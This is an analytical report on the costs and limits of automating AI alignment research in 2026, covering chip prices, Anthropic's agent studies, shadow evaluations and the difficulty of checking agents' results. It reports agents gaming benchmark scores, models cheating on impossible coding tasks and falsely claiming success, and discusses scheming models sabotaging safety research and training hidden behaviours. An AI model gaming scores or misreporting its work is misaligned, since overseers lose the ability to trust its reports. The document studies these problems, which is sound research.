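An H200 cost $4.59 an hour in October 2026, according to *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026) by Jarvislabs, a company that rents out chips. Interruptible capacity was half that price, and the largest cloud companies charged $10.00 to $10.60. In July, *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026) by Hyperbolic, a competitor, listed Hyperbolic's own chips at $3.49 and prepaid blocks on Amazon's cloud at about $6 to $7. Both companies have an interest in making their rivals look expensive, but $4.59 is near the middle of the range for a single chip.

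At that price, the chips for one failure cost up to $1,100 and the whole search up to about $2,060, or $14 for each of the 150 or so methods. One human idea cost up to $1,200. So although an agent's hour costs about a thirty-seventh of a researcher's, a full search costs more than one idea from a person. It costs less than the four or so human ideas Anthropic bought per failure, which together cost up to $5,100. If the 6.4 hours are clock time for a team of five, the agents overtook the best human idea well before the full 48 hours, after spending about $275, though without the human ideas nobody would have known when to stop.

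The April figure of $22 an hour includes model training, which the August figure of $4 leaves out, so comparing them overstates the fall in price. An August agent that keeps a chip in constant use costs about $8.60 an hour. That is still less than half the April price, but the experiments were different, so the comparison doesn't show how fast the price of the same research is falling.

Renting chips has become more expensive. Jarvislabs' earlier *H200 Price Guide* (2025) lists an H200 at $3.80 an hour in November 2025, so the company's price rose by about a fifth in a year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of an H100, an older Nvidia chip, on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. It also reports that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip. A grant that assumes falling chip prices could run out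 early, and a group with money may still have to wait for chips.

Each additional hour of research also seems to improve safety less. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places on the leaderboard for two of the failures. On deception, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5 under Petri, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model is reading), the mid-ranked method gained 6.2 points and the winner 6.6. The evidence is thin, because the audit covered only four methods for each failure. But it suggests that after a while the agents were improving their benchmark scores without making the models much safer, and that some of the money for a longer search might do more good if spent on better tests.

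### What the prices leave out

Neither price includes the staff time spent building the test environment. Wen and colleagues worked hard to make their datasets difficult to game, but the agents still found ways, which no one on the team had predicted, to score well on the math and coding data without solving the problem. The team ended up using only the chat data for the main search and saving the other two sets for testing. They had also done many development runs, which showed them, for example, that agents do worse when people prescribe a fixed workflow. The $18,000 covers only the run that followed this work.

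In August, people had to choose and check the benchmarks. For each candidate, they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses to make sure that the labels were right and that the test provoked the intended behaviour. Ten failures, each with three to five scored benchmarks and one hidden benchmark, come to 40 to 60 tests, or 2,000 to 3,000 items, not counting rejected candidates. At $150 an hour and two minutes an item, which is my assumption, the reading alone would cost $10,000 to $15,000. Some of the tests are parts of the same benchmark, which may have saved work. For comparison, the agents and chips for all ten failures cost up to about $20,600.

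Designing the environment probably took longer than reading the items. If one researcher spent three months on it at $150 an hour, the labor would cost about $78,000, nearly four times as much as the agents and chips. The $4 probably leaves out some inference too, since it is the price of a research agent and the study also used models to survey the literature, check code and grade answers.

Whether the agents' results were useful depended on the work put into the tests. Without that work, an hour of agent time was just as cheap but produced nothing useful. When Chen and colleagues gave a team only one prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71 percent of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2 percent of one gap and widened the other by 12 percent. They repeated the experiment with three separate jailbreak benchmarks, and again almost none of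 the improvement carried over to tests the agents hadn't seen.

So the scarce input in these studies was human judgment, and people used it mostly for measurement. The agents produced methods easily, and starting from a researcher's idea did not improve their scores. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, says that designing benchmarks and metrics is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research generally, and expects that agents could take over most of the rest. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that people still play a pivotal role in that work, particularly in coming up with ideas.

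Some of this work can be reused. Anthropic has released the code for both studies, so another group can start without rebuilding everything, and a good set of tests can serve many searches. But benchmarks become too easy as models improve, and people then have to find or build new ones.

No outside replication of either study seems to have appeared by December 2026. In the closest later work, *Athanor* (2026), agents ran all of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. They used public data and cost about $12,000 in chip time and inference. Their clearest limit was the narrow range of their ideas. According to the paper, anyone with tokens, chips and an automatic score for the behaviour they want could use this approach in future. For much safety research, the score is the hardest of these to get.

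### When the experiments need large models

On a small model, the agent and its chip cost about the same per hour. Chen and colleagues also did two runs on much larger open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Each run used twelve agents for seven days, each with its own eight H100s. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, and Petri scored every version of the model they submitted.

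Running twelve agents for 168 hours takes 2,016 agent-hours, or about $8,100 if inference still costs $4 per agent-hour. The run uses 16,128 chip-hours. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which its publisher updated in October 2026, lists an H100 at $5.97 an hour in prepaid blocks on Amazon's cloud. At that price, the chips cost about $96,300.

| | Small model, one failure | GLM-4-32B, ten behaviours | Qwen2.5-72B, ten behaviours |
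|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 240 | 2,016 | 2,016 |
| Inference at $4 an hour | $960 | $8,100 | $8,100 |
| Chip-hours | up to 240 | 16,128 | 16,128 |
| Cost of chips | $1,100 | $96,300 | $96,300 |
| Chips as a share of the total | 53% | 92% | 92% |
| Attempts scored | about 150 | 340 | 227 |
| Cost per attempt | $14 | $307 | $460 |

These figures use list prices, and Anthropic may have paid much less. But chips would still make up three quarters of the bill at $1.49 an hour, the lowest price IntuitionLabs found. The table also leaves out the chips and inference for the audits, which took 548 conversations for each version of the model.

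Both runs lowered the average Petri score over the ten behaviours, where 1 is the safest score and 10 the worst. It fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller of the two models and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger. On the larger model, the winning version appeared 80 hours before the end of the run, and none of the 112 later attempts beat it. The chips for those 80 hours cost about $46,000 at Amazon's price, though nobody could have known in advance that the search had already peaked.

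With models of this size, experiment compute becomes the main cost, and cheaper agents barely reduce the total. If inference were free, the small-model search would cost 47 percent less, but the large-model runs would cost only 8 percent less. A funder who pays only for API credits would cover the smaller part of the cost.

Long experiments have the same effect as large ones. In 48 hours, a chip can test 96 methods that take half an hour each, or one method that takes 48 hours. Chen and colleagues note that some failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days, so researchers need many long runs to observe them. They worry that alignment research will therefore speed up less than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. As one remedy, they propose training models to predict which experiments will work, so that chips go to the most promising ideas. Until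 those predictions are reliable, somebody has to choose the experiments, and a researcher who can rule out a bad idea in advance saves far more when an attempt costs $460 than when it costs $14.

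## Which tasks still need a human researcher

How much of a research project an agent can take over depends partly on how much of it people have already worked out. For this reason, *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, distinguishes pipeline automation from research automation. Automating a pipeline takes little new insight, because people have already designed the procedure. Hobbhahn expects agents to start with simple procedures, then move to more elaborate ones that contain more expert knowledge. Later, they would build large parts of new techniques while people do most of the conceptual work. In the last stage, agents would also do the narrow conceptual work that the pipeline needs, while people steer and verify.

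Some pipelines will mature sooner because people have better procedures in those fields. In red-teaming, thousands of agents could attack a model around the clock with methods that people devised. In evaluations, agents could build and improve a million complex test scenarios while people decide which threats to test for. Research automation, where the agent also has to come up with the ideas, looks much the same in every field. Hobbhahn doubted that the models of the time were good enough for it. He was more hopeful about monitoring, where he expected small changes, such as rewording a monitor's prompt or combining several monitors, to improve results without much insight.

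Most projects contain both kinds of work, so what agents can do varies a lot from one step to the next.

### Choosing the problem

People still decide what the frontier laboratories work on. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) divides the companies' AI research into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions, and concludes from public sources that agents have taken over the decisions least. People set the higher-level directions and approve steps that are hard to reverse, such as a large training run or a release. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human contribution was setting the direction.

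The companies might keep these decisions because they don't trust agents with them, even if the agents would choose well. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested how well agents choose. Six models each received seven recent papers on language processing, with the code but no suggested direction. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments, estimated the chance that each experiment would pass a threshold the model had set, and ranked them. Each model did this once as a single agent and once as a team. Other agents then ran all the experiments, including the lowest-ranked, and three language models judged the results.

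Of the 415 experiments, the judges considered 194 sound, valuable and new. A single agent produced such experiments at a cost of roughly $8 each. Most of the 194 were fairly predictable, but 73 went beyond the paper with an idea that the reviewers thought few researchers would have listed. Of all the proposals, about 44 percent matched a list of obvious follow-ups, and only 5 percent opened a new direction. On one paper, all eight runs of the four larger models began with the same check of the same argument.

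The agents were worse at choosing among their own proposals. Their top choice matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke could not show that it was better than the experiment the agent had listed first. Reading the code and searching the literature did not measurably improve the agents' forecasts either. A fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five proposals, was about as accurate.

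These results are limited because language models did all the judging, including some that had proposed the experiments. Each experiment also had to finish within 45 minutes on one chip. The models were compared with chance and with other copies of themselves, not with human researchers, who might have ranked the proposals no better. *ForeSci* (2026), a benchmark of 500 judgments about where AI research is heading and which problems to attack, supports the same conclusion. It describes a failure called "evidence-decision decoupling", in which an agent's decision doesn't follow from the evidence it gathered.

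In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), David Africa, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, predicts that strategic choices will be the last part of alignment research that AI takes over. He argues that these choices combine technical, empirical, philosophical and institutional knowledge. He says his evidence is mostly negative, because even people who expect AI to automate experiments soon have not claimed that it can make such choices.

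Cheap agents might also make people worse at choosing research questions. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning about a "flattening of the difficulty profile" of a field. If anyone can hand any question to an AI system, researchers may lose their sense of which questions are hard and which are most important to answer. No data support this prediction yet, but it gives funders some reason to keep paying people to work on problems themselves.

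### Building the measure of success

Once a group has chosen a problem, somebody has to decide what would count as solving it. Chen and colleagues describe a division of labor in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. If a failure has no benchmark, the agents have no score to improve. A failure may lack a benchmark because it is new, or because it was too minor in earlier models for anyone to test for it. Either kind could become dangerous in a more capable model.

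Africa thinks most of his team's research is stuck at an earlier point, which he calls formalization. This means turning a vague concern into a precise question that someone can investigate. For example, a model is deceptively aligned if it only appears to have the intended aims, and formalization would mean defining this well enough to write a test and be confident that it tests the right thing. According to Africa, three of five research agendas say explicitly that they have not found the right precise questions yet. An agent can suggest twenty definitions, but a person has to decide which one captures the concern. In March 2026, Africa guessed that AI help might double the speed of this work, and he expected no bigger change within 18 months.

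Hobbhahn is more optimistic than Africa about agents building evaluations. He considers this a narrower skill than AI research in general, and thinks specialised agents could maintain millions of good evaluations at least one model generation before agents can automate AI research as a whole. The two forecasts are compatible because Hobbhahn is mostly talking about writing and improving test scenarios, while Africa is talking about deciding which threats the tests should cover and the definitions that follow from that decision. In Hobbhahn's plan, people keep making that decision until the final stage.

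Some of the remaining work could move to agents too. Chen and colleagues propose a system that turns a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic evaluation. They also suggest training a model on earlier generations of AI systems to predict which failures the next generation will have. With either, a person would still have to decide whether the behaviour in a transcript is a failure, and people may disagree about subtle kinds of misbehaviour.

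### Proposing ideas

The results of Anthropic's two studies seem to conflict on whether agents need people to give them a research direction. In April, Wen and colleagues gave each of nine agents a different vague direction and compared them with nine agents that had none. The team with directions improved faster and finished with a higher score. In August, Chen and colleagues gave agents a researcher's idea to start from in each of 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups performed about equally well.

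The April team also measured how varied the agents' ideas were. They had Claude sort each idea into one of eleven families of method, and then calculated the Shannon entropy of the result:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. H is about 3.2 bits if nine agents work on nine different families, and about 0.5 bits if eight work on one family and the ninth on another. Without assigned directions, the agents quickly converged on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. Wen and colleagues call this entropy collapse, and assigning directions prevented it.

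Both findings can hold partly because people gave the agents a general area to explore in April and a specific method in August. The agents had to implement that method faithfully before they could change or abandon it. Wen and colleagues had also tried specific ideas, written by Claude, and got much worse results than with vague directions. Many ideas that sounded principled did not work, and the agents spent compute on them that they would otherwise have moved elsewhere. So neither study found that a specific starting idea helps.

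That does not explain everything, because Chen and colleagues also gave the five agents in a team five different human ideas. This should have varied the agents' approaches much as the directions did in April, but it did not improve the results. The difference may be due to the problems themselves. Sycophancy and the other August failures already had well-known remedies. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95 percent used one general type of training. These approaches worked, so it did little harm that so many of the methods were alike. On the April problem, the known methods had performed poorly, so a team had more to lose if its agents all used them.

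The August agents also started with more information, because they had the literature survey. When Chen and colleagues removed it in a single trial on sycophancy, the agents closed 21 percent of the gap instead of 29. The survey may have served the same purpose as a human direction. The August agents were also a later version of Claude. Nobody has tested these explanations separately. The April comparison involved only one team of each kind, so part of its result may be luck.

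Sceptics of automated research often say that models lack research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing before anyone has tried them. Wen and colleagues reply that if only the final results matter, a team may need diversity more than taste. Their study supports this for problems that can be scored automatically. The people who wrote the directions contributed variety, which takes little expertise and which a program may also be able to supply. In two of the August runs, a language model rejected any idea that was not novel enough. The winning methods were then more novel than the researchers' ideas and did at least as well on the scored benchmarks. Results on a separate audit were mixed. The method for power seeking was much safer than before, but the one for sycophancy was less safe.

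This argument assumes that a team can afford many attempts and can recognise the good ones afterwards. In Kanke's study, the agents had to choose before any experiment had run, and they did not clearly outperform a very simple rule. Taste therefore matters most when attempts are expensive or when no score will show which one succeeded.

### Running experiments and interpreting the results

Agents now do most of the practical work of running experiments. In Kanke's study, 412 of 415 experiments finished and produced a number. Pistillo and colleagues report that, as of November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase, and that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday.

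The best evidence that this is not enough for open-ended research comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton-led experiment. The researchers ran what they call a shadow evaluation, in which agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers and the papers' own authors graded the results. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not find the answers online or remember them from training. The graders had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the answers in much more detail than an ordinary conference reviewer.

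Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One, with authors from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, a topic close to safety research. The other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was built to handle. The authors wrote the questions for the agents without hinting at promising approaches. Each agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, then had six days, $3,000 in API credits, rented chips and access to the web. It could also use several AI tools to review its drafts.

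The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People fixed a bug in the agent software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. Before the experiment, nine of eleven colleagues who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

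Both papers were still clear rejections, with the persona paper scoring 2 and the other paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The graders objected to small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, to conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and to dense writing. In the other project, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded it, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Africa, who graded the persona paper, found its experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

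Both graders said that the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches, and the problems began when the first tests went badly. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never seriously changed course after that, although it had 110 hours left. The AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that the papers were not good enough and pointed out many of the faults that the graders later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

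Both agents also left more than half of their API credits unused. They failed to find a use for the money and compute they had. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and other agent software. That agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. Its paper had many of the same faults.

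The study is small, covering two questions and five runs, including pilots and the repeat. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Africa had argued a few months earlier that judgment would be the bottleneck, although Nguyen's score was even lower than his. More capable models have appeared since, and Kanke found that several of them propose worthwhile experiments quite often. But those were single small tests, and the agents never had to recover from an unfavorable result.

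Chen and colleagues used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and their agents improved on all ten failures. The agent software was different, but the score was probably the more important difference. An agent that gets a low score after 30 minutes has a reason to try something else. Wen and colleagues argue that an agent can also look in the training logs for the cause of a bad score, fix the settings and run the experiment again. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to work out for themselves whether a failed experiment meant that the idea was wrong or that the test was too weak. People still have to make that judgment and recognise when a project should start over.

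### Arguing about systems that do not yet exist

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people judge its quality. In "number-go-up" research, the main question is whether a metric improved. In what he calls normal science, people ask whether a result is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data and whether the mathematics is correct. He puts much of alignment research in this second group and calls that work empirical. People judge the third kind, conceptual research, mainly by thinking the argument through. His standard examples are philosophy and forecasting the distant future. Some alignment research is also conceptual because it concerns AI systems that nobody has built yet.

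Agents can write conceptual arguments, but people are not very good at telling which ones are right. Carlsmith points out that philosophy and futurism have a much weaker record of agreement and clear progress than the sciences. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) adds that alignment research contains many fuzzy tasks, where agents could unintentionally produce convincing but wrong safety assessments.

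Carlsmith argues that automating empirical research would help people evaluate agents' conceptual research. People can evaluate research by examining either the work itself or the process that produced it. To examine the work, they can use AI systems to help find mistakes, which is one form of scalable oversight. To examine the process, they can study how agents that do well on tasks people can check behave on tasks people can't. Researchers can test both approaches in experiments, and automated empirical researchers could run a huge number of those. If the experiments went well, people would have better grounds for trusting agents with conceptual work. More compute would then lead to more conceptual research indirectly, by first improving how people evaluate it.

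He is not sure how far this would go. He doubts, for example, that such methods could help an average crowd worker judge new research in string theory. The plan also needs agents that behave the same way whether or not people can check them, which an agent deliberately hiding its aims would not do.

The April study was a small attempt at the first step. Wen and colleagues say that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let researchers automate work on problems that can't be scored automatically. But the one method they tried on a production model made no measurable difference, so extending automation from empirical to conceptual research is still a plan.

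In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a reader objected that normal science also needs conceptual work, for example to notice that a measurement rests on a wrong assumption. Carlsmith answered that people have a decent record of evaluating sciences such as biology and physics, and that commercial pressure should help solve the remaining problems. The shadow evaluations support both of them, because the agents made conceptual mistakes in ordinary empirical research and experts recognised those mistakes without much difficulty. But the evaluation took days of work from people who already knew the subject well.

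### Evaluations, institutions or intelligence

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that the main barriers to automated alignment research are structural, and that useful automated research depends on building institutional capacity, which does not grow just because models improve. The paper rejects what it calls the "big" claim, that the limited ability of AI systems holds the research back and that alignment research would therefore speed up as these systems became more capable and more dangerous. Some forecasters conclude from this claim that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

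Hobbhahn gives examples of barriers like these. Improving physical security can take months or years, and changing how a company's staff work takes about as long. A safety method that involves large training runs also needs support from the company's leadership at a time when everyone else wants the same chips. Smarter agents alone would not remove any of these obstacles.

Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck is moving to evaluation design. Their view, like the position paper's, implies that smarter agents are not the most urgent need, but it suggests hiring people who can design tests rather than building up institutions. The August study supports their view for failures that researchers already understand. With the company and its agents unchanged, the gains carried over to unfamiliar tests only when people had first supplied several good benchmarks.

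For open-ended research, the shadow evaluations count against both views. The agents had money, freedom and reviewers who told them what was wrong, and they still could not produce a good paper. A better institution would not have fixed that, and although better measures might have, nobody knows how to automatically score whether a research question has a good answer. At least in mid-2026, the agents' ability was still one of the bottlenecks.

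The position paper is more convincing about the work before and after the search for a method. Wen and colleagues note that a method used in production also has to use hardware efficiently and fit the company's existing systems, and somebody with authority has to weigh these requirements against the gain in safety. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. More capable agents would need less help, but the company would also have to let them make more decisions without asking. If the critical period lasts only 6 to 12 months, there may be too little time to make such changes or build good evaluations after it has begun.

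The table sorts research tasks by what could be done with compute in late 2026. The first group also needs some human time, but little of it goes into judging whether the research succeeded.

| What compute can buy | Task | What people still provide |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Writing research code, repairing machines and running experiments | A clear specification and access to the machines |
| Now | Surveying earlier research | A decision about which findings matter |
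| Now | Running an established procedure, such as a known attack on a model | The procedure and occasional checks |
| Now | Listing small follow-up experiments | The choice of which ones deserve a larger study |
| With human-built measures | Finding training methods that reduce a known failure | Several benchmarks, including some the agents never see |
| With human-built measures | Improving a monitor | Realistic test cases with known answers |
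| With human-built measures | Writing large sets of test scenarios | The threat to test for and a definition of failure |
| Not yet | Turning a vague concern into a precise test | The judgment that the test captures the concern |
| Not yet | Answering an open-ended research question | A standard for a good answer and the decision to start over |
| Not yet | Setting a research agenda | A view of which problems matter most |
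| Not yet | Settling arguments about future AI systems | Most of the evaluation, because no experiment can decide the matter |

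## How the agents' results are checked

Agents can already produce results faster than people can check them. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe this problem at Purdue University in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic or a whole field, access to papers and software, and an instruction to make progress and not stop. Within a few weeks, the agents had produced material for 45 papers and plans for 8 programmes of laboratory experiments. At three working days per item, one person would need about 160 working days to check all 53. Gusev and Bernal Neira think three days is more likely too low than too high.

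The subscriptions cost $800 a month. At the prices AI companies charge per token, the agents' first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000. Reviewing the output at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers would cost about $192,000. None of the output was safety research, and the authors have found no major error in the part they have checked. But a safety group that wanted to check everything from this much AI labor would also have to spend far more on reviewers than on agents.

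In a survey of 637 scientists that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, most of those who saved time with AI spent a quarter or less of that time checking its output, but 46 percent spent more.

### More results, the same reviewers

Suppose a safety group has 120 hours a month for checking results and a careful check takes six hours, so it can check 20 results a month. Suppose also that half of the results are sound, and that nobody can tell which ones without checking.

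| Results a month | Share the group can check | Sound results it confirms | Sound results left unchecked | Flawed results left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 20% | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 500 | 4% | 10 | 240 | 240 |

Producing 500 results instead of 20 takes 25 times as much AI labor, but the group still confirms only 10. It could instead spend 14 minutes on each of the 500, but shorter checks miss more errors, and even long checks miss many. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials in which peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors that experimenters had put into a manuscript.

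An automated first screen would help up to a point. If it passes 80 percent of the sound results and 20 percent of the flawed ones, four fifths of what reaches the reviewers is sound, and they confirm 16 results a month. Even a perfect screen would raise that only to 20 if the group still checks every result that passes. To confirm more, the group has to shorten each check, hire reviewers, or trust some results that no person has checked.

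Screening may also become harder. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of peer review, starts from the concern that the visible features editors use to screen papers are becoming less informative about quality. In the model, reviewers can also respond by offering less of their time, which makes the problem worse. A research lead who skims agents' reports for signs of care faces the same difficulty, because an agent can easily produce those signs in any report, whether or not the work was careful.

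### From single results to a verdict on a model

Safety results matter most when a company uses them to decide whether a model is safe to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of agents studies the next. People, and eventually agents, combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the new model is scheming, or covertly pursuing an aim of its own. The estimate has to be calibrated, so that if a hundred models are each given a 1 percent chance of scheming, about one of them is scheming. If the estimated probability is low enough, the company deploys the new model, which then helps to assess its successor.

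The plan fails if the first agents are already scheming and sabotage the research, or if the research produces no solution. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside. They argue that even honest agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment, because the assessment depends on two judgments that people make poorly.

Researchers can't safely release a powerful model to see whether it does harm, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and probes of a model's internal activity. Whoever checks the results then has to judge how much these substitutes reveal about the real model. They also have to judge how to combine the results. Even if every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty, the papers may share an assumption, and a reader who counts them as independent evidence will be too confident.

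Scientists in other fields make such mistakes too, but later experiments usually expose them. Physicists believed for decades in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until they gave it up because of new experiments and theory. A company that makes the same kind of mistake about a model may find out only after deploying it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a researcher's note to colleagues on the institute's alignment team, gives this as a reason why safety research could fall behind. Researchers who want to make models more capable can usually try something, observe the outcome and adjust, but for some safety questions the trial itself is dangerous.

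Human researchers also make errors that nobody notices, but Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons to expect worse from agents. First, training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so it removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Second, agents make mistakes that people would not, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Third, for very capable systems, the right solution may rest on arguments that people cannot follow even when they read carefully. Fourth, copies of one agent share their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and their training data, so they are likely to be wrong about the same things. The volume of work makes these problems worse, because hurried reviewers catch fewer errors.

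These reasons rest mostly on argument, with few measurements. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. The tests show that agents produce misleading work when a task is too hard for them, but not that a reviewer would miss it, since everyone knew the tasks had no honest solution. The argument about approval also applies less to agents trained mainly on automatic scores, although those agents learn to satisfy the score. The best data are on the last reason, shared errors.

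### What ten agreeing studies are worth

Suppose a group thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten studies then look for scheming. Each study always clears a model that isn't scheming and wrongly clears a scheming one a third of the time. All ten clear the model. If the studies are independent, the probability that a scheming model would pass all ten is (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. The group can then put the chance that the model is scheming at about 1 in 59,000.

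Now suppose that all ten studies rely on one theory of how language models behave. The theory has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, every study clears every model. A scheming model now passes all ten with a probability of

0.1 + 0.9 × (1/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1

and the chance that the model is scheming is 0.1/(1 + 0.1), or about 9 percent. After the first study alone it would have been 29 percent. So the other nine studies reduce the estimate from 29 to 9 percent, and a thousand more of the same kind would leave it at 9. To get lower, the group needs a study that tests the theory or does without it.

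A standard formula gives a rough measure of this loss for any set of judgments. If n judgments have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured ρ for language models that judged which of two chatbot replies was better. They made ten judges by giving five small open models two different prompts each. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent ones. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation the judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones, however many were added.

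More capable models still made many of the same errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 91 to 93 percent of the pairs correctly, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also found that nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and that all nine were wrong together on 5.1 percent of the items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both were wrong, and that more accurate models had more errors in common.

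All of these experiments used short questions with known answers. The errors in two research papers could be more or less closely related than errors on such questions, but it would be rash to treat ten papers by the same agent as ten independent pieces of evidence.

### The proposed remedies and the replies

Bowkis and colleagues think agents must learn to make these judgments reliably the first time, and that training on human approval will not teach them to. The first of two possible ways they see is generalisation, in which researchers train agents on related tasks with answers people can check and rely on the skill carrying over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design a new experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. To find out whether the skill had carried over, somebody would have to judge the new experiment, which people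 cannot do reliably. The alternative is to predict whether the skill will carry over, but researchers don't have a good enough theory of generalisation to do that.

The second is scalable oversight, which here means splitting a hard judgment into easier ones that people can check. Experts will still disagree on some of these, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Existing methods also rely on the answers being easy to combine, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities with shared errors.

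Bowkis and colleagues also propose compactification, a way to reduce how much reviewers have to read. An agent would condense what it learned from a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original work, and its score would be the accuracy of those predictions. Reviewers could then read 20 studies instead of 500. But the score measures only how faithfully the new studies reflect the old ones, so a mistake that runs through all the original research could pass into the new studies undetected.

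One reader replied that the paper puts too much emphasis on false confidence and too little on bad evidence. The reader expects people to notice that some AI-generated research is poor but not be able to tell which, and so to give all of it less weight. Millions of papers by agents might then change people's minds only as much as thousands by human researchers. That would make automated research less dangerous than Bowkis and colleagues fear, but also much less value for money. This argument assumes that decision-makers are suspicious enough, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason not to be.

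An engineer who tests physical AI systems argued that part of the problem is easier than the paper suggests. Engineers in that field can measure how many of the relevant situations their tests have covered, so judging coverage need not depend on one person's overall impression. The engineer conceded that such methods do not help combine correlated evidence.

A third reader compared the problem with the pricing of mortgage-backed securities before 2008. Analysts used data from years when house prices had only risen to estimate how closely mortgage defaults were related. Each model fitted its data, but the combined losses were catastrophic. The reader doubted that combining the evidence more carefully would have helped, since nobody had a reason to question the data. That data played the same role as the shared theory in the ten-study example, except that nobody had allowed for a 10 percent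 chance that it was misleading.

Carlsmith is more hopeful about judging empirical research, but warns that if AI automates the other sciences late, the methods they develop for judging research done by AI may arrive too late for alignment.

### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

In August 2026 the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, reported on the logs of three of its automated projects. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours. They submitted a couple of hundred pieces of code, each with a hypothesis and a result, and a program scored every submission on a test the agents could not see. The team found the logs hard to read, and researchers who read them often got the wrong impression.

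In the first run, the agents had to teach a model some artificial concepts without making it less coherent. The score rose steadily, and a researcher who knew the task well reported that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. The logs showed that some of them had spent part of their time gaming the score. This did little damage to the result, but the researcher had missed it. The team suspects that researchers who already have an impression of a run ask their AI tools to look for what they expect to find.

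The second of the three runs went best, partly by accident. The agents had to train a hidden behaviour into a model so that later training would not remove it. They reached the top score almost immediately, so they built harder tests for themselves and eventually produced a correct and useful result. Confirming this took effort because the agents had begun describing their work in their own jargon.

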